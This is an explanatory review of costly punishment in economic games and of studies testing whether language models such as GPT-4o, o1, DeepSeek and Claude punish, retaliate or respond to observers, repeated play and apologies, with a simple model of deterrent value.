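# Whether language models adjust punishment to observers, future rounds and apologies

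## Punishment games and what deterrence predicts

In experimental economics, costly punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce another player's. Economists and psychologists have long studied it with simple games played for money, and researchers now use the same games to test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People tend to punish more when others watch, when they expect to meet the offender again, and when the offender has not apologised. A common explanation is that they punish partly to deter, since each of these circumstances affects how much future harm a punishment can prevent. A language model might show the same pattern for that reason, or because it learned from human writing that people behave this way. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing what the games measure and how a player who punished only to deter would play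 them.

### The games

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, so a proposer who expects this should offer almost nothing. But Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, report that offers average around 40 to 50 per cent of the sum and that responders almost always accept them. Acceptance falls quickly towards zero for offers below 20 per cent.

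Rejection is a form of costly punishment, but the amount the responder gives up depends on the offer. A responder who rejects 20 out of 100 gives up 20 and the proposer loses 80, while a responder who rejects 40 gives up 40 and the proposer loses only 60. Because responders give up the least when they reject the worst offers, rejection rates are an awkward measure of how much someone wants to punish.

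Other games separate the offence from the punishment. In second-party punishment, the player who was wronged can give up points to punish the offender. In third-party punishment, a player who saw the wrong but was not harmed by it can do so. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) adapts both games for language models. In the second-party game, two players start with 100 points each and may give 50 to the other, which the game doubles. The model is told that it gave and its partner did not, leaving it with 50 points and the partner with 200. It can then give up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner, or do nothing. In the third-party game, one participant gains 30 points by making another lose 50, and the model, as an onlooker, can give up 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. Both prompts describe future interaction as "uncertain", so readers cannot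 tell from the results how many further meetings, if any, a model took into account.

Fehr and Fischbacher (2004), in *Third-party punishment and social norms*, ran the comparison with people. One player, the dictator, divided 100 points with a recipient who had no say. An onlooker with 50 points could spend them to reduce the dictator's income by 3 points for each point spent. About 60 per cent of onlookers punished at each transfer level below half. When the dictator gave nothing, onlookers spent 14 points on average, which took 42 from the dictator. In a further experiment, recipients punished their own dictators much more heavily than outsiders did. Low transfers were still profitable for dictators when only outsiders could punish, but not when the recipient could.

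A public goods game extends the problem to a group. In the version of Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. A player's earnings are:

earnings = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions

Each token contributed returns 0.4 to its owner and 1.6 to the group as a whole. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 32. If one player, the free rider, keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, the free rider earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. Contributing nothing is the most profitable choice whatever the others do.

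Fehr and Gächter then added a punishment stage. After seeing what each member contributed, players could assign one another points, each of which cut the target's earnings for the round by 10 per cent. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three points cost 4 tokens and ten points cost 30. Without this stage, between 53 and 75 per cent of subjects contributed nothing in the last round. When players could punish and the same four people stayed together throughout, 82.5 per cent contributed everything in the last round.

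The price of punishment is also a complication here, because a point removes more from a target who earns more. The first point removes 4.4 tokens from a free rider earning 44 and 2.4 from a contributor earning 24. Casari, in *On the Design of Peer Punishment Experiments*, calls the target's loss relative to the punisher's cost the "fine-to-fee" ratio. He shows that a common experimental design lets this ratio vary, which confounds findings on why, whom and how much people punish. Li and Shirado avoid this problem by always removing five points for each point the punisher pays.

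The last game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Li and Shirado's one-shot form, two players have 100 points each and choose at the same time whether to cooperate by giving their points to the other, who receives double, or defect by keeping them. If both give, each ends with 200. If both keep, each ends with 100. If only one gives, the giver ends with 0 and the keeper with 300. Repeating the game lets each player respond to what the other did before. If both players know which round is last, neither has a selfish reason to punish in it, and a purely selfish player who reasons backwards from that round finds no reason to punish in any earlier one. Experimenters can avoid a known ending by setting a continuation probability, the chance after each round that the same players will play another.

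### Costly punishment and withdrawn cooperation

Retaliation is any harmful response to a harm received. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it usually means defecting on a partner who has just defected. This deprives the partner of the 200 points that cooperation would have brought, but it also leaves the retaliator 100 points better off in that round, with 100 points instead of 0 if the partner defects again. Someone who expects another defection would therefore keep the points even without any wish to punish, so refusing to cooperate is weak evidence of such a wish.

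Paying 6 points to remove 30 is better evidence, because the punisher gains nothing from the payment within the round. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, a theoretical study of how retaliation could evolve, similarly treats retaliation as a form of costly punishment that is not confounded with the decision to cooperate. Successful cooperation over many rounds also doesn't show that anyone likes punishing. In *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, Fudenberg and Pathak (2010) cite work in which cooperation evolves in repeated interactions without any preference for punishment.

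Even a costly punishment has several possible explanations. In the second-party game above, the partner has 200 points and the model has 50. Spending 6 points to remove 30 of the partner's narrows the gap from 150 to 126, so a player might punish only because it dislikes being behind.

### Deterrence, retribution and reputation

A punisher who aims at deterrence wants to prevent future offences. One who aims at retribution wants the offender to suffer what he deserves, whatever happens afterwards. One who aims at reputation wants to influence what other people think of him.

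*The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) separated deterrence from retribution. In the experiment, 111 men played a series of one-shot games in which a trustee returned 0, 25 or 50 per cent of the money that other players had entrusted to him. The men could then pay to reduce the trustee's payoff. In the open condition, the trustee received a message about the punishment. In the hidden condition, he lost the money but never learned that anyone had punished him, so the punishment could not teach him anything. In a control condition, a computer chose the return, so the trustee had done nothing wrong.

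| Motive | Trustee learns of the punishment | Trustee never learns of it | Computer chose the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Unfair returns draw more punishment | No difference between unfair and fair | No difference |
| Retribution | Unfair returns draw more punishment | Unfair returns draw more punishment | No difference |
| Spite or dislike of inequality | Unfair returns draw more punishment | Unfair returns draw more punishment | Unfair returns draw more punishment |

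The men punished unfair returns more than fair ones even in the hidden condition, and they punished the most unfair returns more heavily when a person had chosen them than when the computer had. They punished even more when the trustee would find out. Retribution therefore explains a good part of human punishment, and people punish more when they can also send the offender a message. Crockett and colleagues acknowledge that this extra punishment may also be partly retributive, if the punisher wants the offender to feel bad as well as lose money.

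The men's stated reasons were a poor guide to why they punished. They rated deterrence well above retribution as a motive (3.06 against 1.75 on a five-point scale), but their retribution ratings were unrelated to how much retributive punishment they had paid for. Studying motives for punishment therefore requires changing the circumstances and observing what people do, not just asking them why they did it.

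Punishing can improve a person's reputation in two ways. It can signal formidability, which *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* says may make people who have seen someone punish less willing to cheat him. A responder who always rejects unfair offers gains this kind of reputation, and in *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* it allows fair offers to prevail in the long run. Punishing can also make someone look trustworthy. *How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking* notes in its review of earlier research that punishment can win social rewards and serve as a sign of good character. A reputation for toughness belongs in a calculation of deterrence because it works by deterring observers, whereas a reputation for trustworthiness works by attracting partners and can be useful even if nobody was planning an offence.

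### A simple model of deterrent value

The deterrent value of a punishment is the future harm to the punisher that it is expected to prevent. The formula below is only an illustration, with invented numbers, but it makes the logic exact. A pure deterrer punishes if V is greater than the cost c, where

V = N·d·h + m·e·h

In the first term, which concerns the offender, N is the expected number of further rounds with him, h is the harm that one offence does to the punisher, and d is how much punishment lowers his probability of reoffending in each of those rounds. In the second term, which concerns the audience, m is the number of observers who will each later have one opportunity to offend against the punisher, and e is how much punishment lowers each observer's probability of doing so.

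N follows from the continuation probability, δ. The chance of at least one more round is δ, of at least two δ², of at least three δ³, and so on. These add up to

N = δ/(1−δ)

which gives 4 further rounds at δ = 0.8 and a quarter of a round at δ = 0.2. Take c = 2, h = 5 and d = 0.3.

| Situation | Calculation | V | Punish at a cost of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.8, no observers | 4 × 0.3 × 5 | 6 | Yes |
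| δ = 0.2, no observers | 0.25 × 0.3 × 5 | 0.375 | No |
| δ = 0.8, no observers, credible apology (d = 0.05) | 4 × 0.05 × 5 | 1 | No |
| δ = 0.2, four observers (e = 0.15) | 0.375 + 4 × 0.15 × 5 | 3.375 | Yes |

With no observers and no apology, punishment becomes worthwhile once δ exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. An apology affects the case for punishment by changing d, the amount by which punishment lowers the probability of reoffending. Suppose an unrepentant offender would reoffend with probability 0.4 if let off and 0.1 if punished, so d = 0.3. If a sincere apology means he would reoffend with probability 0.1 if let off and 0.05 if punished, d falls to 0.05 and punishment would prevent little. An apology that nobody believes does not change d.

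Real punishments may deter less than the example assumes. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* reports a two-round game in which 44 per cent of players punished a partner who had let them down. The punished partners returned fewer points in the next round and were more likely to punish back, so d may be zero or even negative. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, review a wider range of evidence and reach a similar view, that punishment often prompts retaliation and that punishers are frequently trying to catch up with or overtake their targets. When Nikiforakis let the targets of punishment strike back in a public goods game, average contributions declined about as fast as they do without punishment. A fuller formula would subtract the expected loss from being punished in return. But a deterrer acts on the d he believes in, and he may well be wrong about it.

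An effect on observers has better support. Chen, Zeng and Ma (2020) found in *The source of punishment matters* that third-party punishment did more than second-party punishment to convince onlookers that unfair sharing was unusual and unacceptable. The value of e may therefore depend on who punishes.

### The cues should interact

In a prompt, an audience cue is information about who will learn of the punisher's choice. An acknowledgment cue is information that the offender has admitted the wrong, apologised or offered compensation. A change in punishment when one of these cues is added is not enough to show deterrence. A retributive player may also punish a remorseful offender less because the offender seems to deserve less, and a model that has only learned that apologies precede forgiveness will do the same.

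Because N multiplies d, the formula predicts that an apology lowers V less when δ is smaller. In the example, the apology lowers V by 5 when δ is 0.8, by about 0.31 when δ is 0.2, and by nothing when δ is 0. A pure deterrer who will never meet the offender again should therefore ignore the apology. Each observer who may later offend against the punisher adds 0.75 to V. An observer who can never affect the punisher adds nothing, so a player who punishes more in front of such observers is reacting to something other than deterrent value.

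Yes-or-no choices can hide these effects. When punishing costs 2 and δ = 0.8, adding the four observers raises V from 6 to 9 if the offender has not apologised. This doesn't change the decision, because V exceeds the cost either way. If the offender has apologised, the observers raise V from 1 to 4, which makes punishing worthwhile. A model that makes the same choice with and without observers in one version of the game may therefore be reasoning correctly about deterrence, so the test needs to vary the cost of punishing or let the model choose how much to spend.

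The prediction also depends on the formula's assumption that only harm to the punisher counts, which is one side of an old dispute. *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* (Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues, 2012) tested theories that punishment evolved to uphold group norms against theories that it evolved to increase the punisher's own gains from cooperation, and people's behaviour matched the latter. A language model might still give weight to harm to other players. It would then have a forward-looking reason to punish an offender it will never meet again if others will, and an apology could justifiably change its decision. To rule this out, a prompt has to state that neither the offender nor the observers will play further rounds with anyone.

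## How language models punish and retaliate

To test whether observers, future rounds or apologies change how much a language model punishes, researchers first need to know how much it punishes without them. Several research groups have measured this since 2023, using different games and models. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the results may not hold for current ones.

### Victims and onlookers

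Li and Shirado tested ten models 100 times each in their two punishment games, where a model can give up 6 points to remove 30 from an offender. The models come in five pairs, each with a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and a model that answers directly. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B, the pair is the same model with its reasoning mode on or off. The table also gives results from their ultimatum game, in which each model named the lowest offer out of 100 points that it would accept.

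| Model | Second-party punishment (trials out of 100) | Third-party punishment (trials out of 100) | Lowest acceptable offer (mean, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 | 10.0 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4 | 59 | 6.8 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 100 | 100 | 9.2 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking (reasoning) | 74 | 81 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79 | 100 | 21.9 |
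| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92 | 97 | 20.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 74 | 100 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 96 | 100 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 57 | 59 | 21.2 |

GPT-4o rarely punished a partner who had given it nothing, but it almost always punished a stranger who had taken points from someone else. o1 showed a similar gap but punished less often. No model punished more often as the victim than as an onlooker, although for some models the difference was small.

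People do the opposite. In Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments, victims punished more heavily than outsiders. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the victims and outsiders in those experiments were responding to the same offence. In Li and Shirado's games, the victim's partner keeps his own points, whereas the onlooker sees someone take points from another player, and a model might treat taking as worse than not giving. Punishing also uses up a larger share of the victim's points, because the victim has 50 left when deciding and the onlooker has 100.

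Even so, GPT-4o's results do not look like deterrence. An agent that punishes only to prevent future harm to itself should punish a partner who has just exploited it at least as readily as a stranger who exploited someone else, because the partner seems at least as likely to exploit it in the future. But GPT-4o punished the stranger more than seven times as often as the partner. This is weak evidence, since neither prompt specifies whether the players will meet again.

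Reasoning models reduce the enforcement of norms less consistently than Li and Shirado say in their abstract. Reasoning was associated with less second-party punishment in all five families, by between 9 and 39 trials out of 100. But third-party punishment fell in only three families and rose slightly in the other two, from 95 to 100 for DeepSeek and from 97 to 100 for Claude. Li and Shirado's explanation is that reasoning makes models favour their own payoff. If that were the only cause, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude should also have stopped paying to punish strangers, because they gain nothing from that either.

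The Claude and Qwen3 comparisons isolate the effect of reasoning better because each switches a mode on and off within one model, while GPT-4o and o1 are separate models that may differ in other ways. Third-party punishment moved in opposite directions in the Claude and Qwen3 comparisons, rising by 3 trials for Claude and falling by 41 for Qwen3.

The prompts also always listed punishment as Option A and doing nothing as Option B. Language models sometimes favour an answer because of its position, and Li and Shirado recommend that future work randomise the order. In their prisoner's dilemma and public goods game, Option A meant cooperating, so a model that preferred Option A would both cooperate and punish. Gemini-2.0-Flash chose Option A in at least 96 of 100 trials in each of the four games, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning did so in at least 92. Position may therefore explain part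 of these two models' high punishment rates, but it cannot explain DeepSeek-R1's, because that model never chose Option A in the two cooperation games and chose it in 79 and 100 of 100 trials in the two punishment games.

The ultimatum results are thresholds rather than rejection rates, but a threshold implies which offers a model would reject. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning named almost exactly 20 points every time (standard deviation 0.7), so it would have rejected an offer of 10 in virtually every trial and accepted an offer of 25. The other averages are harder to convert because the answers varied more. For example, o1's answers had a mean of 6.8 and a standard deviation of 14.2. Since none could be below zero, many must have been close to zero and a few much higher. People rarely accept offers well below 20 per cent, so GPT-4o, with an average threshold of 10, seems more willing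 than people to accept a low offer.

A model that punishes readily in one game may not do so in another, so a single punishment rate is a poor summary of how punitive it is. Gemini-2.0-Flash punished its partner in all 100 second-party trials, while GPT-4o did so in only 13, yet Gemini's average threshold in the ultimatum game was slightly lower than GPT-4o's. This is unlikely to be because of how many points the partner loses for each point the punisher gives up. When a responder rejects an offer of 9, the proposer loses 91 points, or about ten for every point the responder gives up, which is twice the ratio in the second-party game.

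### The price of punishing

Li and Shirado's models always faced the same price for punishing, so we cannot tell from their choices whether they weighed that cost against anything. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) varied the price. It compared 1,159 people with 4,068 model agents in a third-party punishment game. The agents were 1,017 copies each of GPT-3.5-turbo (version 0125), o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 (0324) and DeepSeek-R1 (0528). DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models. Each copy received a description of one human participant, including age, gender and scores on psychological tests. These descriptions add some variety, but 1,017 copies of one model are still not comparable to 1,017 different people.

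In each of 60 trials, one player divided 30 points with another. The split was either equal or favoured the divider, from 16:14 to 20:10. The onlooker had 10 points and could reduce the divider's earnings to zero for a price of 0 to 9 points. The game was anonymous, and the instructions explained that every trial involved new players.

A player who punishes only to deter stops once punishing means giving up more points than the deterrence is worth. A player who punishes as often for 9 points as for 1 either expects to prevent a great deal of harm or is not making this comparison. Here the onlooker acts anonymously and never meets the same players again, so punishment has no deterrent value, and an onlooker who punished only to deter would never give up any points.

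All four models punished more often than people. The odds of punishment were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the price of punishing rose. The models behaved more as if following a rule. Their punishment jumped from the equal split to 16:14, where the divider keeps only one point more than half, and then stayed about as high up to 20:10.

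Liu and colleagues also asked the people and the agents to rate how pleasant and how intense their emotions were before and after each decision, on scales from −100 to 100. For most of the models, the ratings were closely related to the choices that followed, though they don't show that a model feels anything. The correlation between pleasantness and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini and −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with −0.19 for people. GPT-3.5 was the exception among the models, at −0.10.

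Liu and colleagues compared the influence of emotion and price by training a program to predict each decision and calculating how much each factor changed its predictions. In the table, a positive number means that stronger emotion or a higher price made punishment more likely, and a negative number means that it became less likely.

| Player | Influence of reported emotion | Influence of price |
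|---|---|---|
| People | 0.189 | −0.286 |
| o3-mini | 0.567 | −0.229 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.556 | −0.182 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.444 | −0.091 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.079 | 0.142 |

DeepSeek-V3 responded to the price of punishing about a third as strongly as people did, and GPT-3.5 became more likely to punish as the price rose. The two reasoning models responded more like people. DeepSeek-V3 therefore came fairly close to ignoring the price, but this is not true of language models in general.

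A weak response to price may also be reasonable, because a player who objects strongly enough to unfairness would pay 9 points to punish it as readily as 1. But neither the models nor the people who paid were weighing the price against future harm to themselves, because punishment could not prevent any.

In a second study, Liu and colleagues removed the question about emotion, and both people and models punished less. The question had a larger effect on GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than on people, and about the same effect on o3-mini. People also punished more after rating their emotions than after solving a maths problem on the same kind of grid, so responding on a grid does not by itself explain the effect on people.

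This experiment does not rule out that the models merely learned the link between emotion and punishment from their training text, although Liu and colleagues argue that it does. People in human writing often say they are angry and then take revenge, and a model that has just reported a strongly unpleasant emotion may simply continue that pattern. Studies of other cues should leave out the emotion question because it raises the baseline.

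### Punishing when rewards are available

In both of these studies, the only alternative to punishing was to do nothing. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also let models reward each other. Seven copies of the same model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that did not. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among the group's members.

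Members of the group with sanctions had another 20 tokens to keep or spend on one another. Each token spent either gave the recipient 1 token as a reward or took away 3 as a punishment. In total, each agent earned 52 tokens in a round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

The next table shows how often each model chose the group with sanctions, how many punishments it gave per reward, and how often its agents were free riders (contributing 5 tokens or fewer). The human figures come from the experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach that the game copies.

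| Player | Chose the group with sanctions (%) | Punishments per reward | Free riders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.9 (final periods) | 1.66 | close to 0 (final periods) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5 | 0.00 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6 | 0.06 | 0 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 28.0 | 0.60 | 69.3 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 47.6 | 0.08 | 51.4 |
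| o3-mini, low reasoning | 42.9 | 0.22 | 7.2 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100.0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70.5 | 0.88 | 29.5 |

Every model gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people did the opposite. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt whether the models understand deterrence. GPT-4o hardly punished when it could also reward, but in Li and Shirado's third-party trials, where it could only punish or do nothing, it punished in 98 of 100.

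Some of the ratios are low simply because agents had few or no free riders they could punish. The groups of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B had none. o1-mini's agents often did free ride, but they usually chose the group without sanctions, where nobody could punish them. The human ratio averages over all periods, including those before contributions had approached the maximum. GPT-4o is the clearest case of a model that avoided punishing when it had some reason to punish, since its agents contributed only 13.7 of their 20 tokens on average and could have contributed more.

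The ratio also doesn't show how much the models spent. A group that gave one punishment and two rewards has the same ratio as a group that gave 100 punishments and 200 rewards. Rewards also cost less than they seem to, because two agents who give each other one token end up where they started, while two agents who each spend one token to punish the other both lose 4 tokens.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the agents' written reasons for their decisions. In the models whose cooperation grew over time, about 31 per cent of the explanations for punishments and rewards mentioned avoiding retaliation. An agent calculating deterrence would consider this. But the models' written reasons may be as poor a guide to why they acted as they did as the men's were in Crockett and colleagues' experiment.

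Punishment can fail to deter, as it did with one o1-mini agent. The agent joined the group with sanctions in the first round and contributed 10 tokens. Other members punished it, and it ended the round with a loss of about 11 tokens. It then moved to the group without sanctions and contributed nothing, explaining that free riding there was more profitable. In the earlier formula, d would be zero or negative for an offender who can leave.

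In a further test, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tripled the price of punishing, with one run each for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini. Llama-3.3-70B's agents still always chose the group with sanctions and contributed about as much as before. This is weak evidence about whether they would have paid the higher price, because they rarely had anyone to punish.

### Misdirected punishment

Punishment is unlikely to deter free riding if it falls on the people who contribute. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that some models punished contributors. The paper is a working draft mainly about how models respond to the structure and length of a game, but an appendix reports what happened when they could punish. Teo used six Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Qwen3 has since replaced this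 family.

Four agents played ten rounds of a public goods game with the same endowments and returns as Fehr and Gächter's. After seeing the contributions, each agent could assign 0 to 10 punishment points to each of the other three. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and removed 3 from the target.

| Model size (billion parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment received per extra token contributed | Correlation between punishment received and punishment given in the next round |
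|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 | 0.04 |

The chance to punish raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens in the human data that Teo uses for comparison, but slightly lowered them in models of every size. The model results come from prompts that called the punishment a "deduction". When Teo called it a "fee", the 7-billion-parameter model contributed 16.0 tokens in the final round, slightly more than without punishment. The 14-billion-parameter model's final contribution ranged from 5.9 to 10.7 tokens depending on the word used.

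Three of the six sizes directed more punishment at players who had contributed more, which economists call antisocial punishment. The largest model directed more at low contributors. Among people, antisocial punishment can be revenge by free riders against the cooperators who punished them. Teo checked whether agents that received more punishment in one round punished others more in the next, and found almost no relationship. Teo concludes that the models punish reflexively and not in response to what others have done to them. Two of the three antisocial sizes already targeted high contributors in the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to avenge, but the third, the 7-billion-parameter model, targeted low contributors in that round.

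The agents may not have retaliated simply because they didn't know they had been punished. Teo's appendix reproduces the prompts, and the one for the punishment decision lists only what each member contributed in the current round, not the punishment the agent received before. Without that information an agent cannot retaliate, so the correlation would have been close to zero whatever the model's tendencies. Punishment was also anonymous, so even an agent that knew it had been punished could not have known whom to punish in return.

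The same problem may explain why contributions did not rise. None of the contribution prompts in the appendix mentions a punishment stage or any punishment received. If the agents saw these prompts when punishment was possible, they had no threat to respond to and could at most have noticed that they had earned less than expected. Teo's results therefore do not show whether Qwen 2.5 retaliates or whether the prospect of punishment would make it contribute.

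The finding about antisocial punishment does not depend on this, since the agents did see what everyone had contributed. But Teo calls the finding unstable and says it needs replication, because it changes with model size and prompt wording. The program that read the answers also counted any it could not interpret as zero punishment. Teo expects this to have little effect on the relationships in the last two columns, although zeros scattered at random would make both look weaker than they are.

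Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues avoided part of this problem by telling agents in their prompts how many punishment tokens they had received. But the agents got new identifying numbers in every round, so they could not recognise a repeat offender or take revenge on a particular punisher. Neither study can therefore show whether a model uses costly punishment to retaliate against the specific player who harmed it.

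### Defecting in return

Most of the earlier evidence on retaliation comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a player can retaliate only by defecting. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games. Newer models had overtaken all three by the time a journal published the study in 2025, so it is mainly of historical interest.

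One opponent was a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. GPT-4 was just as unforgiving when Akata and colleagues changed the order of the options, their labels and the units of the payoffs.

GPT-4 may have been maximising its points, although its behaviour looks like a grudge. Defecting earns the most in every round against a partner who always cooperates, and a selfish player who knows which round is last has no reason to cooperate. This reading is supported by another version of the experiment, in which Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 defected in every round, starting before the partner had made a move, so it was not responding to a harm it had already received.

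GPT-4 became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the other player could sometimes make mistakes, and started cooperating again in the third round. Akata and colleagues based this test on research showing that people are also more likely to forgive when they know that others can err. A player who punishes to deter would have a reason to behave this way, because a partner who defected by accident does not need discouraging. So would a retributive player, because an accident deserves less blame. A model that has merely learned that people forgive mistakes would do the same. Akata and colleagues set the randomness of the models' answers to its minimum, so the result is a single pattern of play rather than a rate over many trials.

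Measuring retaliation by defection requires comparing what a model does after its partner defects with what it does after its partner cooperates, because many models defect without provocation. In Li and Shirado's one-shot prisoner's dilemma, o1 cooperated in 16 of 100 trials and DeepSeek-V3 in 3, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-30B with reasoning never cooperated. If DeepSeek-R1 defected after its partner did, it would therefore be hard to call this retaliation.

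Li and Shirado's repeated public goods game comes closer to the right comparison. They put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four, in every possible mixture, and ran 100 ten-round games with each mixture. After each round, the agents learned what the others had chosen. GPT-4o kept cooperating at a high rate when the other three players were also GPT-4o. When some were o1, which contributed much less, GPT-4o's cooperation declined over the rounds, and it declined faster when more were o1.

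GPT-4o therefore responds to defection by others, but this may not be retaliation. A player who contributed 100 points got only 50 of them back, so withholding them was profitable in itself. Withholding them also hurt the other contributors as much as the free riders. GPT-4o may have been protecting itself from exploitation or following the majority.

### Floors and ceilings

High baseline rates limit what an experiment on cues can find, because a model that already punishes in nearly every trial can hardly punish more when the prompt adds an observer. In Li and Shirado's third-party game, seven of the ten models punished in at least 95 of 100 trials. If an observer raised GPT-4o's rate from 98 to the maximum of 100, a standard test with 100 trials in each condition could not distinguish the increase from chance (p ≈ 0.16). o1, which starts at 59, would have to reach about 73 for the difference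 to be statistically significant, which is a large increase but a possible one.

The reverse problem arises when a model rarely punishes. o1 punished its partner in only 4 of 100 trials and GPT-4o in 13, so an apology could do little to reduce punishment. A researcher who tested only GPT-4o could easily find that observers affect how often victims punish but not onlookers, and that apologies affect onlookers but not victims. Both findings could reflect how often the model punished without an observer or apology.

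Raising the price of punishment may bring some models below their ceiling, but Liu and colleagues' results suggest that it will not work for every model, since DeepSeek-V3 responded only weakly to the price and GPT-3.5 responded in the wrong direction. Making the offence milder may not help either, because the models punished a 16:14 split about as readily as a 20:10 split. Some reasoning models are more promising. Qwen3-30B with reasoning punished in a little over half of the trials in both of Li and Shirado's games, and o3-mini responded to the price almost as strongly as people did. If a model stays at its ceiling whatever the price, researchers should not report an unchanged punishment rate as evidence that the cue had no effect.

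## Whether observers change the decision to punish

### How observers affect people

People spend more on punishment when somebody will know what they spent. *Audience effects on moralistic punishment* (Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien, 2007) showed this in two experiments on third-party punishment with students at the University of Pennsylvania. In the first, one player had trusted another with money. The second player could have split it at $20 each but kept $39 and left the first player $1. Other students then received $7 each and could spend any part of it to reduce the second player's earnings by $3 for every dollar spent.

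Some of these students were anonymous. They sealed their payment in an envelope and dropped it into a bin on the way out, so nobody could tell how much any one of them had spent. The others knew that they would count the money with an experimenter. Nine of the 24 anonymous students (38 per cent) and nine of the 19 observed students (47 per cent) paid something. The difference in the amounts they spent fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06, one-tailed). Kurzban and colleagues then compared how many students in each group spent more than half of their money, and the groups clearly differed (p = 0.002). They turned to this test only after the first fell short, but the result remains significant after correcting for all the other cutoffs they could have chosen.

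The second experiment used a less ambiguous offence. In a prisoner's dilemma, one player cooperated and the other, who moved second, defected. The defector took $30 and left his partner nothing, when both could have had $25. The onlookers now had $10 each, and a third group knew they would have to stand up and tell a room of 14 or 16 participants what they had spent. In the table, the average for punishers alone is total spending divided by the number of students who paid.

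| Who would know | Students | Paid to punish (%) | Average spent, all students ($) | Average spent, punishers only ($) | Average loss to the defector ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 31 | 42 | 1.06 | 2.54 | 3.18 |
| An experimenter | 26 | 65 | 2.54 | 3.88 | 7.62 |
| Experimenters and the other students | 30 | 67 | 3.17 | 4.75 | 9.51 |

More students punished when they were observed, and those who punished spent more on it. Defecting had earned the defector an extra $5, and the average punishment was large enough to make it unprofitable in both observed groups but not in the anonymous one.

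This does not show that people punish more in front of others to deter. The games were over, and Kurzban and colleagues think the students probably did not expect to meet their audience again. No student mentioned being observed in their written explanations of the decision, but they may have been hiding this motive or unaware of it.

Being observed may also affect punishment by victims less than punishment by onlookers. Kurzban and colleagues cite an experiment by Bolton and Zwick, who hid responders' choices from the experimenter in a version of the ultimatum game. Responders punished unequal offers about as often as when the experimenter could see their choices. But the proposer who had made the unfair offer still found out, because he lost his money. The experiment therefore removed only the experimenter as an observer, who could do no more than approve or disapprove.

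### Three kinds of audience

Observers can give a punisher different reasons to punish, depending on what they can do later.

| Audience | What the punisher can gain | When the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Possible future offenders | Fewer offences against him | They will never be able to harm him |
| Possible future partners | More trust and better opportunities to cooperate | They will never deal with him |
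| Experimenters and monitors | Approval | They cannot tell what he chose |

Only the first gain is part of deterrent value. The observers in Kurzban and colleagues' experiments belong in the last row. They include the other students, who could only approve or disapprove during the experiment.

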